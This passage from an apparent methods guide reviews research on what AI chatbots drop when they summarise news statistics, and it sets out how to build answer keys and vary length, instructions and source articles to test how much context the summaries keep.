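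Trienes and colleagues also had experts rate how important it was for a summary to answer each question. Across the four collections, the models' priorities matched those ratings only weakly. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average rank correlation, at 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On the trial abstracts, GPT-4o scored 0.24, lower than the 0.31 of a baseline that chose content at random.

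All three physicians who rated the trial questions gave the statistical results 5 out of 5, but the models' summaries gave those results weight equivalent to only 2.5 on the same scale. The summaries gave recommendations 4.6, while the physicians gave them 2.0 on average, and one objected that drawing implications was the reader's job. However, the physicians gave one detail of method, the selection of participants, only 2.3, which was less than the models did. One physician thought it unnecessary because trials are fairly standardised. News surveys are much less standardised, so physicians' ratings are a poor guide to what a newspaper reader needs. Three raters is also a very small sample, and their ratings correlated with one another at only 0.46.

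The newest of the 13 models was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A later paper, *What Matters to an LLM?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found a similar hierarchy in news articles. Seven models summarised each of 3,000 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles ten times, at lengths from 10 to 100 words in steps of 10. Each word's score was the number of those ten summaries that contained it. Names and main events scored highest, supporting details scored in the middle, and peripheral background scored as low as words like "but" and "if". About half of the words that appeared in any summary appeared in only one of the ten.

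This is closer to the question because it is about news, but a count of single words can't show whether "212" still referred to gig workers. Six of the seven models were also small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the seventh was a September 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3.1.

Length, then, clearly affects how much method and statistical detail a summary keeps, at least in trial abstracts and with older models. That fits SVT's guess about Copilot's short answers. But a shortage of space doesn't explain why the denominator should be the thing to go. "Survey finds 62% of gig workers have worked while ill" is ten words long and leaves no room for context. With ten more words, a writer could produce this:

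> An insurer's survey found that 62% of 212 gig workers, defined to include online second-hand sellers, had worked while ill.

This sentence includes the sponsor, the denominator and the category boundary. Few chatbot summaries are shorter than 20 words. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the human summaries were shorter relative to their sources than the models' summaries, yet raters found them more informative. So the models in that experiment left out information that people included in proportionally shorter summaries.

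### Details that are easy to delete

Part of the explanation may be grammatical. Writers often put a definition or a denominator in a modifier, a word or phrase that narrows a noun, such as "who did gig work in the past year" after "adults". A sentence usually remains grammatical without its modifiers, so they are an easy place to save words. The invented survey's finding could shrink like this:

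1. "Of 212 opt-in panel members who had done gig work in the past year, including selling second-hand goods online, 62% had worked while ill."
2. "Of 212 adults who had done gig work in the past year, 62% had worked while ill."
3. "Of adults who did gig work in the past year, 62% have worked while ill."
4. "62% of gig workers have worked while ill."

The second version omits the opt-in panel and the category boundary. The third also omits the 212 people, so readers can no longer tell that the figure comes from a sample. The fourth makes something people did at least once in a year sound like their occupation. Each version reads more smoothly than the one before, and readers can't tell from the last one that words are missing.

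Liu and colleagues found the pattern that this explanation predicts. In all five kinds of text they studied, noun phrases had fewer modifiers in the models' summaries than in the human ones, with gaps of 0.04 to 0.19. The models' sentences also had less nesting of one phrase or clause inside another, with gaps of 0.05 to 0.24. These gaps are differences between normalised scores, not counts of missing words. The models also scored lower on both measures in each of the 24 languages of the European Union laws. Liu and colleagues suggest that the simpler sentences help to explain why raters found some of the models' summaries more coherent.

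This is still indirect support. Counting modifiers doesn't distinguish "controversial" in "a controversial survey" from "opt-in" in "an opt-in survey", and human writers may use more adjectives anyway. Nobody seems to have checked which modifiers the models dropped. The same explanation would fit the shift to generic claims that Peters and Chin-Yee measured in science summaries, since removing the words that limit a claim often makes it generic.

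The grammatical explanation also can't account for every omission in the invented article, because the reporter did some of the shortening. The article's first sentence already says "gig workers", and the definition, the 212 and the sponsor appear in later sentences. A model that copies the first sentence leaves out these details without deleting any modifiers, because it either processed too little of the article or ranked the later sentences too low.

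### The fact's place in the article

The evidence that models favour the beginning of a news article, and so put context near the end at risk, is real but modest. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* found only a small bias. Zhou and colleagues used a different measure, the average position of the words that a model kept:

bias = Σ I(t) · p(t) / Σ I(t)

Here *I(t)* is the importance score of word *t*, and *p(t)* is its position, from 0 at the start of the article to 1 at the end. A model that drew evenly on the whole article would score about 0.5. A crude baseline that took only the opening words scored 0.228 on news. The models also drew more on the beginning, though less strongly than the baseline, and this tendency was stronger in news than in dialogues.

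Studies differ on which part of a longer document models neglect. *ARC* (2025), a study of summaries of long documents, found that models drew on the beginning and the end and neglected the middle. This pattern was most pronounced in legal cases, where human summaries did not follow it. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) also found that models took too little evidence from the middle. If news summaries worked this way, a methods paragraph at the very end would be fairly safe. But *Lost-in-the-Later*, a study of question answering in English, Spanish and Danish, found that models tended to overlook whatever came later in the text they were given, which would put that paragraph at the greatest risk. Most news stories are short, so it isn't clear that either result applies to them.

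Results also conflict when a model summarises several articles at once, as a chatbot does after a search. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that summaries were closest to whichever article came first. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) varied whether a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article came first and found almost no effect, with word-overlap scores typically differing by less than 0.02. The findings may be partly compatible, since the first study found the effect mainly in meaning rather than wording. A summary could take its main point from the first article without using more of its words. If a chatbot asked about gig workers first reads a rewrite that never names the insurer, its summary could be more likely to leave the insurer out.

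A more basic difficulty is that reporters put the most important facts first, so a model that chose facts purely by importance would also seem to favour the beginning. Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Lost After All* that this accounts for most of the apparent bias. They also object to the usual method of tracing a summary sentence to its source by shared wording, because it fails when a model rephrases heavily. They instead matched sentences by meaning for five models and six collections of texts, and found that models used all parts of a document better than earlier studies had suggested.

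The trial abstracts offer a rough way to separate place from importance, because abstracts usually describe the methods before the results. Trienes and colleagues included a baseline that copied the opening of each abstract up to the word limit. At 100 words, these scores show what it kept and what GPT-4o kept:

| Question about the trial | Opening of the abstract | GPT-4o's summary |
|---|---|---|
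| What was its design or setting? | 80% | 64% |
| How were participants selected and divided? | 69% | 57% |
| What was the main outcome? | 20% | 79% |

GPT-4o left out methods that appeared early in the text but included an outcome that appeared later. In these texts, the kind of fact mattered more than its position. Moving the methods to the top of a news story might therefore help less than the studies of position suggest. The cleanest test would be to move the sentence about the 212 gig workers from the end of an article to the beginning and compare the summaries, but none of these studies appears to have done this with survey context.

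### Summarising and checking are different tasks

A model may be able to recognise that a statistic needs context and still leave the context out, because the user asked for a summary and not a check of the statistic. The most relevant experiment, in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), is about flawed statistics rather than missing context. It compared how six models treated the same statistical claim when they reviewed it alone and when they had to combine it with other sources.

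In the combining task, a model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, such as a company's customer retention, and then had to give a single estimate. One source backed its number with a description of its method and some statistics, which were sound in some trials and impossible in others. In one impossible case, the source reported 75% retention among 2,400 customers, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. By the formula for the margin of sampling error, that interval should have been about 3.5 points wide, not 0.06.

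When the models reviewed that kind of claim alone, they identified the flaw 95% to 100% of the time. No model caught a subtler flaw in a marketing claim, a p-value too small for the test behind it, more than 23% of the time. The models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so Pradhan and Goley counted only answers that named the specific flaw.

To measure how far a model relied on the source in the chat, they used an index:

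reliance = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

In this formula, *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the source's figure and *c* is the average of the others. A score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the source's figure. When the other three sources all disagreed with the source, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. The model never missed the impossible interval in a review, but in the chat it gave that interval almost as much weight as a valid one.

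The models' written reasoning suggests that they rarely checked the statistics. For the impossible interval, the five models with visible reasoning questioned the statistic in only 12% to 29% of trials. Questioning it did not always help: in one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" but still estimated retention at 52–55%, close to that source's 49% and far from the other sources' 82%.

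Pradhan and Goley also tested two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1, using a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained the probe to separate valid from impossible statistics in one field, then tested it in another. When claims were presented on their own, its average scores were 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the chat, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. This drop to near chance is striking, though the first two scores are a little inflated. The paper also gives credit when a probe separates the two groups but swaps their labels, as happened in several tests.

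They then tried telling the models to check. A general instruction to think critically made little difference. A checklist naming the exact statistical tests to apply had these effects on reliance:

| Model | Impossible statistics, no instruction | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, no instruction | Valid statistics, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
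| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

In Pradhan and Goley's results, the checklist made three models more selective, although they conclude that prompting brings blanket scepticism rather than selective judgement. All three relied more on valid statistics than on impossible ones, and the checklist widened that gap from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4, from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus 4.5, and from 0.08 to 0.23 for Sonnet 4.5. Both Claude models also trusted valid statistics less. Qwen and OLMo relied more on impossible statistics with the checklist, which doesn't fit the conclusion of blanket scepticism either.

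The experiment shows that when the task changes, a model can fail to use an ability it has. It is unclear whether this also explains lost denominators, because the models were giving estimates, not writing summaries, and nobody counted what they left out. Work by Trienes and colleagues gives some support for the link. When they asked models to rate the importance of the same questions directly, GPT-4o's ratings on the trial abstracts correlated with the physicians' at 0.56, compared with 0.24 for the priorities in its summaries.

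### Training and product design

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers. If raters like smooth prose and don't notice a missing denominator, training will make such answers more common. This explanation is plausible but only partly supported. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the raters who preferred human summaries had read the sources. A rater who compares two chatbot answers without opening the article is much less likely to notice what is missing.

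Pradhan and Goley report that the training procedures they examined strengthened models' tendency to accept claims that sound methodical, without teaching them to verify the numbers. This is evidence that training can reward the appearance of rigour, but it concerns which sources a model accepts rather than which facts it omits. No study seems to have compared the same model's summaries before and after this kind of training and counted how often they included the sample, denominator and definition behind a statistic.

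Liu and colleagues found that the models they tested compressed their sources less than people did, which is evidence against the related idea that training has made models too brief. However, they used the models through a developer interface. A consumer app may add hidden instructions to keep answers short, and we can only guess how such instructions affect the context a summary includes.

The other explanation from product design is that a chatbot may never have read the whole article. Paywalls and publishers' restrictions can leave it with only a search excerpt or an opening paragraph. The closest evidence is on research papers. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, to score how strongly the abstract, discussion and conclusion of about 14,000 articles from eight journals each stated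 the article's main result. In six of the journals, all outside the humanities and social sciences, the discussion made the weakest claim. A chatbot that saw only the abstract would therefore miss some of the caution.

Thelwall gave the model full articles to score and did not test a chatbot that had only the abstract. The result shows that an excerpt can be worded more confidently than the full text. It does not show that chatbots work from excerpts, and the idea that they do so with news often enough to matter is still conjecture.

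If it does happen, it could cause summaries to attach the wrong figures to a statistic as well as leave figures out. The first two sentences of the invented article give the 62% and the 1,204 adults. The 212 gig workers come in the third sentence, and the insurer comes last. A chatbot with only the first two sentences could not supply the right denominator, and might well give 1,204 instead.

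## Choosing test articles and writing the answer key

A summary can't keep a sample size that the article never gave, so a tester has to write an *answer key* before reading any summaries. The key lists the context items that each article contains.

### Finding the articles

The test set should include polls, official statistics, health studies and company surveys, because reporters leave out different facts in each.

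Survey stories are rare enough to need a systematic search. For *How survey results are reported in the media*, Bethäuser, Menold and colleagues (2025) searched 10,185 articles that the German news magazine *Der Spiegel* published online in the second half of 2023. The German word for "survey" appeared in 265 of them, or 2.6%. Only six of those were science stories, so a tester needs another way to find health research. For *Disclosure of study funding and author conflicts of interest in press releases*, Sumner, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) started with press releases from universities and journals, then looked for news stories about the same studies. This takes more work, but it gives the tester the press release and the journal article behind every story.

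The economy pages are the best place to look for official statistics. *Data Journalism, Impartiality and Statistical Claims* (Cushion, Lewis and Callaghan, 2016) examined a month of British broadcast and online news from autumn 2015 and found a statistic in 75% of items about the economy but only 6% of items about crime. A tester looking for company surveys should not search for phrases like "commissioned by", because that would find only the articles that name a sponsor.

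The tester should draw articles at random from the search results, since anyone choosing them by hand will tend to pick the worst ones. But many articles have little context to lose. Only 48 of the 265 *Der Spiegel* articles gave the survey's source, the number of participants and anything about the statistics or method. The tester can reasonably draw more heavily on articles like those 48, provided the reported results say so.

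The articles should also be newer than the model's training data. Otherwise, a sponsor named in the summary may come from the training data instead of the article. A new article can report an old survey, so the tester should check when the results first came out. The tester should also turn off web search, which could add details from outside the article.

Invented articles eliminate the memory problem, because no model can have learned in training that 212 people in the invented survey had done gig work. But they can easily be unrealistic. The gig-work article fits its denominator, definition and sponsor into five short sentences, which few real reports do. The tester should include some invented articles and report their results separately.

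### What reporters leave out

Researchers have counted context items in news stories for decades, mostly in coverage of election polls. *Reporting the polls* (Louwerse and van Dijk, 2021) averaged the results of 13 such studies from ten countries. One of the 13, *Polls, Polls, and More Polls* (Welch, 2002), covered American newspapers during the 2000 presidential campaign. For health news, *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention* examined 130 online stories about treatments and other interventions. The table shows how often stories included four of the context items. A dash means the researchers did not report a separate figure.

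| News coverage | Sample size | Question wording | Margin of error | Sponsor or funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polls, average of 13 studies (Louwerse and van Dijk) | 43% | 32% | 25% | 67% |
| *Washington Post* on its own polls (Welch) | 84% | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| *Washington Post* on other polls (Welch) | 3% | 0% | 3% | 79% |
| Surveys in *Der Spiegel*, 2023 (Bethäuser and colleagues) | 44% | – | – | – |
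| Surveys in *Bild*, 2023 (Bethäuser and colleagues) | 22% | – | – | – |
| Online health news (*Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention*) | 68% | – | – | 25% |
| Health news, 2011 (Sumner and colleagues) | – | – | – | 9% |
| Health news, 2015 (Sumner and colleagues) | – | – | – | 10% |

The averages in the first row combine countries with very different rates. The margin of error appeared in 84% of a small set of Danish front-page stories and in none of the Singaporean ones. Spanish law requires newspapers to print it, yet only 46% of the stories in the Spanish study did. Reporting may be improving in Germany, where The Loop's *How powerful are polls in influencing election outcomes?* puts the share of media reports with a margin of error at 2% for 1980 to 2002 and 23% before the 2021 election. Even then, the margin was often in small print below the poll or at the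 end of the report.

*Der Spiegel* and the tabloid *Bild* both named a source for the survey in about 86% of their articles. The source was often only the name of an institution or polling firm, so readers may still not know who paid for the survey. *Bild* reported in 52 words that a Freddie Mercury performance had been voted the most memorable festival moment of all time in "a new major poll", and gave no details of the poll.

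News stories about health research usually omit the funder, so that detail is already missing when a chatbot summarizes them. In the 2011 set, Sumner and colleagues found the funding source in 94% of journal articles, 29% of press releases and 9% of news stories.

British broadcasters and the BBC's website were not much better with statistics in general. Cushion and colleagues found 4,285 references to statistics, of which 43% named no outside source and only 35% came with some context. Their standard for "some context" was low. They counted a report that 9% of police officers felt valued, although the reporter described the source only as "a recent major survey".

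Because of these gaps, the answer key has to record whether each context item is available in the article. A model that repeated every sample size in the articles would still give one in only 44% of its summaries of the *Der Spiegel* articles and 22% of its summaries of the *Bild* articles. A tester who only checked each summary for a sample size would report that the model had dropped 56% of them for *Der Spiegel* and 78% for *Bild*, when it had dropped none. The *retention rate*, which is the share of available items that the summaries kept, avoids this mistake.

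The details available to the model also depend on what the tester pastes in. *Der Spiegel* sometimes gave survey details only in an infographic, so a model that receives just the article's text does not have them. Other items don't apply to every statistic. An average of many polls, for instance, has no single set of interview dates.

### When to use the original survey report

The original survey report can serve as a second reference, but it can be used to count omissions only if the model had it too, as a chatbot that searches the web may have. If a summary of the gig-work article gave interview dates that weren't in the article, the model might have made them up or found them elsewhere, and the tester could only find out by checking the original report. A tester also needs the report when the article is vague or wrong, since a model can summarise a mistaken article faithfully.

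Finding the report can be difficult. Bethäuser and colleagues tried to trace the research behind seven randomly chosen *Der Spiegel* articles. They easily found four papers, found a fifth survey but not its paper, and could not identify the other two sources with certainty. Of the 130 health stories, 78% gave neither a full reference nor a link to the study. Testers should save a copy of any report they find. One *Der Spiegel* article linked to a polling firm's description of its methods, but that page's content changed in March 2024, when the magazine stopped working with the firm.

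### One row for each statistic

The answer key is a spreadsheet with one row for each statistic and one column for each context item. Each cell contains the article's exact words for that item, or "not available", along with a grade for how much the item matters.

A tester first has to decide which numbers get a row in the answer key. Cushion and colleagues counted a figure as a statistic only if it could support a comparison or an inference about a wider situation. By that rule, the share of gig workers who worked while ill gets a row, but a £300 million contract price does not. The 212 and the 1,204 in the gig-work article don't need their own rows because they are context for the 62%.

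Giving each statistic its own row matters most when an article reports several polls. Welch counted such an article once, based on what it reported for most of the polls, so an article with sample sizes for two out of three polls counted as giving the sample size. That works for grading newspapers, but in a test of summaries it would hide the third poll's missing sample size, and the third poll might be the one the summary mentions.

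Copying the article's exact words helps testers avoid reading into it facts they already know. It also shows which part of a phrase matters. The invented article describes the sponsor as "an insurer that sells sick-pay cover", so the tester should decide in advance whether a summary that says only "an insurer" is enough.

### Which context a summary can leave out

Summaries have to leave things out, so marking one down for an omission may seem unfair. There is also some evidence that too much context makes it harder for readers to take in. Louwerse and van Dijk cite a study by Wichmann in which readers understood a poll's method better when an article gave four details about it rather than one, but did worse with eight. A test that counted every item equally would reward summaries for including more detail than readers can absorb.

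A grader should sort the items into three grades. *Material* items change what a reasonable reader concludes, *useful* items change only how confident the reader should be, and the rest are *minor*. To test whether an item is material, the grader can write down what a reader would conclude from the statistic alone, and then with the item added. For the invented survey's 62%, the first conclusion might be "Most couriers and drivers have worked while ill." The definition is material because adding it changes the conclusion to "Most people in a group that includes online sellers of second-hand goods have worked while ill, and the rate for couriers and drivers is unknown."

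British advertising rules take a similar approach. CAP, the committee that writes the code for non-broadcast advertisements, says in its guidance that advertisers should include the sample size "where omitting it would be likely to mislead consumers", though not every advertisement has to state one. CAP also warns against implying that a result applies to the general population if the company surveyed only people who already used its product, which makes the population material for company surveys.

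The same kind of item can be material in one article and minor in another:

- **Margin of error.** In a random poll of 1,000 voters, a lead of 48% to 46% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the poll can't show who is ahead. The margin on a lead of 70% to 25% is about 5 points, and leaving it out changes nothing.
- **Interview dates.** They are material for a voting poll taken just before a party leader resigned, but usually minor for a survey about working while ill.
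- **Definition.** A BBC report gave a 25% rise in violent crime from police figures, alongside a separate survey that suggested crime overall was at a record low. Without the words "incidents reported to police", readers would conclude that violence itself had risen by a quarter, when people may only have reported more of it. In a story about the number of countries hosting a football tournament, few readers need to know how the organisers define a country.
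- **Name of the polling firm.** This is minor for most readers, although it is the item that reporters include most often.

Materiality is partly a matter of taste, and a user who asks for a single sentence has accepted that some context will be lost. But the material items often fit in a few words, as the 20-word summary of the gig-work survey showed. If a model has no room for them, it can leave out the number too. For example, "An insurer's survey suggests that many gig workers work while ill" has no percentage for readers to misinterpret, so the tester should not count the missing denominator against it.

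### Grading the key

Two people should grade each key independently and finish before anyone reads a summary. A grader who knows the model always drops the sponsor may start to treat sponsors as minor, or as material if they dislike the model.

The graders need practice. In the study of misleading data by Fu and colleagues, four annotators each tried 5% of the material and compared notes. Two people next coded 15% independently and settled their differences in a shared codebook. One person then coded most of the rest, and others made spot checks. That would be too little for an answer key, because materiality is harder to judge than most of what researchers code in news stories. The three coders who worked with Bethäuser and colleagues reached an agreement of only 0.75 (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) even on whether an article gave a sample size.

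For part of their 2011 set, Sumner and colleagues used a second coder and picked one of the two answers at random when the coders disagreed. For the 2015 set, two people coded everything and discussed their differences, and a third person decided the few that remained. The second method suits an answer key better because the discussion often shows that a rule is unclear. The tester should also keep each grader's original grades so that others can check whether the results depend on them.

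Here is a key for the 62% in the invented article, turned on its side to fit the page:

| Context item | Exact words in the article | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | "131 of those 212 had worked while ill" | Material |
| Category boundary | "included selling second-hand goods online" | Material |
| Sponsor | "An insurer that sells sick-pay cover" | Material |
| How respondents were chosen | "online from an opt-in panel" | Useful |
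| Population | "adults"; "gig work in the past year" | Useful |
| Total sample size | "1,204 adults" | Minor |
| Question wording | Not available | – |
| Margin of error | Not available | – |
| Interview dates | Not available | – |

Three of the article's six available items are material, so a summary that keeps only those three has a retention rate of 50% overall and 100% for material items. The rate for material items is the fairer measure of a short summary.

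The total sample size is graded minor because the 1,204 adds little for a reader who knows about the 212, and is misleading on its own. Graders are most likely to disagree about the opt-in panel. Some could call it material because volunteers tell us nothing reliable about gig workers in general, while others could reply that readers would still conclude that working while ill is common, only with less confidence. The second view seems slightly better, but the tester should settle the question in the codebook and apply the same rule to every article that uses such a panel.

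### A key for the 45% figure

News coverage of the EBU's 2025 study of AI assistants is useful for practicing how to write an answer key. Models released in 2026 may have been trained on that coverage, so it is no longer suitable for the test itself.

*AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) is an article by DW, Germany's international broadcaster, which took part in the study it describes. The article opens by claiming that four AI assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time". The third column of this key gives what a tester would find in the full EBU report, the second reference.

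| Context item | Words in DW's article | In the EBU report | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category boundary | "at least one significant issue"; 31% had "serious sourcing problems" | A significant issue on any criterion, including a lack of direct sources | Material |
| Sponsor | "22 public service media organizations, including DW" | The same broadcasters, with their demands of AI companies and regulators | Material |
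| Denominator | "3,000 AI responses" | 2,709 answers | Useful |
| Questions | "common news questions" | 30 core questions | Useful |
| Differences between assistants | Gemini had "significant sourcing issues" in 72% of responses | Any significant issue: Gemini 76%, the others 30% to 37% | Useful |
| Versions tested | Not available | Free versions | Useful |
| Test dates | Not available | Late May and early June 2025 | Useful |
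| Instruction in the prompt | Not available | Use the broadcaster's own sources where possible | Useful |

Which faults the 45% includes matters because most readers will take "misrepresent" to mean that the assistants got the news wrong. 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem, so answers whose only significant fault was sourcing could make up as many as 25 of the 45 percentage points. Some sourcing faults do misrepresent the news, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster. But an accurate answer with no links would also count towards the 45%, and few readers would call that misrepresentation.

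The sponsors matter because they had an interest in the result. The broadcasters wanted more control over how AI companies use their content and were pressing regulators to act. In a statement about the EBU study, DW's director general, Barbara Massing, also called for creators to get a fair share of the money that tech companies make from that content. As with the insurer, that interest is a reason to check the definition behind the figure.

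DW's denominator is slightly wrong. The broadcasters collected more than 3,000 answers, but the 45% refers to the 2,709 answers to the core questions. A summary that repeats the 3,000 is faithful to the article, and the difference is too small to change anyone's conclusion. The answer key should include only what the article states. For example, DW never gives the test dates, so a summary without them has not dropped anything, even though a reader could estimate them from DW's mention of an assistant that named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him.

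DW's other statistics need their own rows in the answer key. For example, DW reports that 53% of the answers to its own questions had significant issues. A summary that gave 53% as the result for all 22 broadcasters would apply a correct number to the wrong group.

Other coverage of the same figure would need different keys. The EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) already had the phrase about misrepresenting news 45% of the time in its headline, but it gives the correct definition further down. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* has a similar problem, with "an error" in the headline and the correct breakdown in the text. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* names the EBU and the BBC and mentions "at least one significant issue", but it doesn't give the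 number of answers, so its key would mark the denominator as not available.

Tsimitakis (2025), in *AI Assistants Threaten News Integrity and Public Trust, Major Study Finds*, wrote that 45% of answers "contained accuracy issues" and 20% were "completely unreliable". But 45% is the share with issues of any kind, and 20% is the share with significant accuracy issues. A model that repeated both claims would pass a faithfulness check against the article, and only checking them against the EBU's report would reveal the mistakes.

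A Pew Research Center newsletter did much better in three sentences and 60 words. It named the EBU and the BBC, gave the sample size of 3,000 responses, and reported that 81% had a problem, including 45% with at least one significant issue. It did not mention that sourcing faults counted as issues. Both material items would fit in one 21-word sentence: "Journalists at 22 public broadcasters found a significant fault, often in sourcing, in 45% of AI assistants' answers to news questions."

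## Varying the length, the instructions and the source article

A tester who uses an answer key to count the context items kept in one model summary of each article would find a low count hard to explain. The summary may have been too short, the request too vague, or the methods paragraph too far down the article. To find the cause, the tester has to change one of these conditions at a time and keep the rest fixed.

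### Requested length and actual length

The tester should ask for summaries of 25, 50, 100 and 200 words. Even a 25-word summary has room for all three material items in the invented survey article.

Models often miss the length they are asked for. In *LIFEBench* (2025), a test of how well models follow length instructions, 23 of 26 models scored below 60 on requests for an exact length, and summarising was the worst task for 19 of them. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) found that most models write too much, especially when the target is short. *BeLLMan* (2025) found that larger models keep closer to the target. It also tried three wordings on one model, and "summarize in exactly N words" worked best.

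"At most" limits look more reliable, since 19 of the 26 models in *LIFEBench* scored above 90 on them. But a 20-word summary satisfies "at most 200 words", so a tester who used these limits might get summaries of much the same length. *Plan-and-Write* got closer to its target lengths by making models count words explicitly, but this method is also a poor choice here because the extra step could change what a summary keeps as well as how long it is.

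It's simpler to accept that models will miss the requested length, and to record the actual length of every summary. Suppose two models are each asked for 50 words. One writes 52 words and keeps two of the three material items, while the other writes 85 and keeps all three. The second seems better at keeping material items, but its summary may only be longer. If the first model, when asked for 100 words, writes 88 and keeps all three items, the two are about equally good at that length.

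Instructions affect length too. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025), models told to preserve specific morally loaded words from news articles mostly wrote longer summaries than when given a plain request. A model given a list of context items to keep will probably also write more, and some of the improvement in keeping them may come from the extra length.

### Four instructions

The tester should compare four instructions, each of which starts with "Summarise this article in exactly 50 words" or another of the lengths:

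| Instruction | Added wording | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | None | What the model keeps by default |
| Accuracy request | "Do not introduce any inaccuracies." | Whether a general request for care helps |
| Interpretation request | "If you include a figure, keep whatever a reader needs to interpret it." | Whether the model can work out which context matters |
| Explicit list | "For each figure, give the sample size, population, denominator, definition, sponsor and interview dates, if the article states them." | Whether the model can find the items and fit them in |

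The plain request is close to what an ordinary user would type, so it shows which details a model includes by default. The explicit list shows whether the model can include them when asked. If a model keeps 30% of the material items with the plain request and 95% with the list, it can include most of them but doesn't by default, and the company that runs the chatbot could fix this with a standing instruction. If the list raises the rate only to 40%, the model either can't find the items or can't fit them in, and the 200-word summaries should show which. The list also tests whether a model makes up interview dates, since the invented article doesn't give any.

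Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt doesn't state. They collected 60 requirements for three tasks (a travel adviser should warn about the weather, for example) and tested three models with each requirement stated or unstated. Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the success rate by 22.6% on average. The models still met 41.1% of the unstated requirements almost every time, but this fell to 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some cases. "Give the denominator of any percentage" is conditional, so models probably tend to miss it when the prompt leaves it out. However, none of the tasks was summarising, and the models are now old.

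Yang and colleagues also tried prompts with between 1 and 19 requirements and found that models followed each one less well as the number grew, with drops of up to 19%. The explicit list should therefore stay short, because a list of 15 items would partly measure how well a model handles long lists.

The test should include the accuracy request because a careful user might well type it, even though similar wording backfired when Peters and Chin-Yee tried it. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) argues that the wording was weak because models can't reliably judge their own accuracy, and recommends specifying what to include instead. This is advice rather than a finding, but comparing the accuracy request with the explicit list would test it.

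### Evidence that instructions can preserve context

The best evidence for something like the interpretation request comes from a finance paper, *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had GPT-5.4 mini condense 300 sections of quarterly filings and 297 earnings-call transcripts from large American companies into 20 bullet points each. The plain prompt asked for the most material facts. The context prompt included "When including a number, keep the comparison or frame that gives it meaning". Two other models then read either the original or the bullet points and judged whether the company's shares were likely to fall, stay roughly level or rise in the next quarter.

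The table shows how often the judgement differed from the one based on the original. The first row shows how often the models changed their answer after reading the original again.

| What the models read | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original, a second time | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Bullet points from the plain prompt | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Bullet points from the context prompt | 21.2% | 22.1% |
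| The better of two context summaries, chosen by an AI agent | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The context prompt clearly helped with filings, but the improvement on earnings calls was small enough to be chance. Both prompts produced summaries about 4% as long as the original, so extra length doesn't explain the gain. Lee and colleagues also sorted the facts into headline results, context and boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% in the summaries from the plain prompt. The earnings-call summaries lost less context, so they had less to regain.

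They then added the missing context back to the plain summaries of filings that had changed a judgement. This restored the original judgement in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of boilerplate or random facts, so the missing context seems to have caused some of the changes. Allowing longer summaries helped less. In a smaller test with the plain prompt, judgements still changed at well above the rereading rate even when the model could write 40 bullet points.

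This result suggests that the interpretation request may help, but the context prompt was much longer than one sentence. It also explained what the summary was for and told the model to preserve the overall direction of the source, and either of these could have produced the gain. Lee and colleagues measured models' investment judgements rather than the share of context items kept, so a tester can't assume that a similar sentence will make a summary mention the 212 gig workers.

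There is less evidence for adding drafting steps. The agent in the last row of the table compared two models' context summaries, checked them against the source where they disagreed, and picked one, but it did not do significantly better than the context prompt alone. When Lee and colleagues let the agent edit the summaries in early trials, it tended to damage the context they had preserved. Liu and colleagues had also found that asking models to check and revise their drafts helped only a little.

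### Changing one fact in the article

A model that keeps the denominator in half of its summaries may be including it when it matters, or including it about half the time whether or not it matters. A tester can distinguish these possibilities with a paired design, writing two versions of an article that differ in one fact and checking whether the model mentions that fact more often in the version where it matters more.

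Three pairs work well for the invented survey article:

| Context item | Version where it matters more | Version where it matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | "Of these, 26 had done gig work in the past year, and 16 of those 26 had worked while ill." | "Of these, 212 had done gig work in the past year, and 131 of those 212 had worked while ill." |
| Sponsor | "An insurer that sells sick-pay cover commissioned the research." | "A national statistics office tracking employment commissioned the research." |
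| Category boundary | "The survey's definition of gig work included selling second-hand goods online." | "The survey's definition of gig work excluded selling second-hand goods online." |

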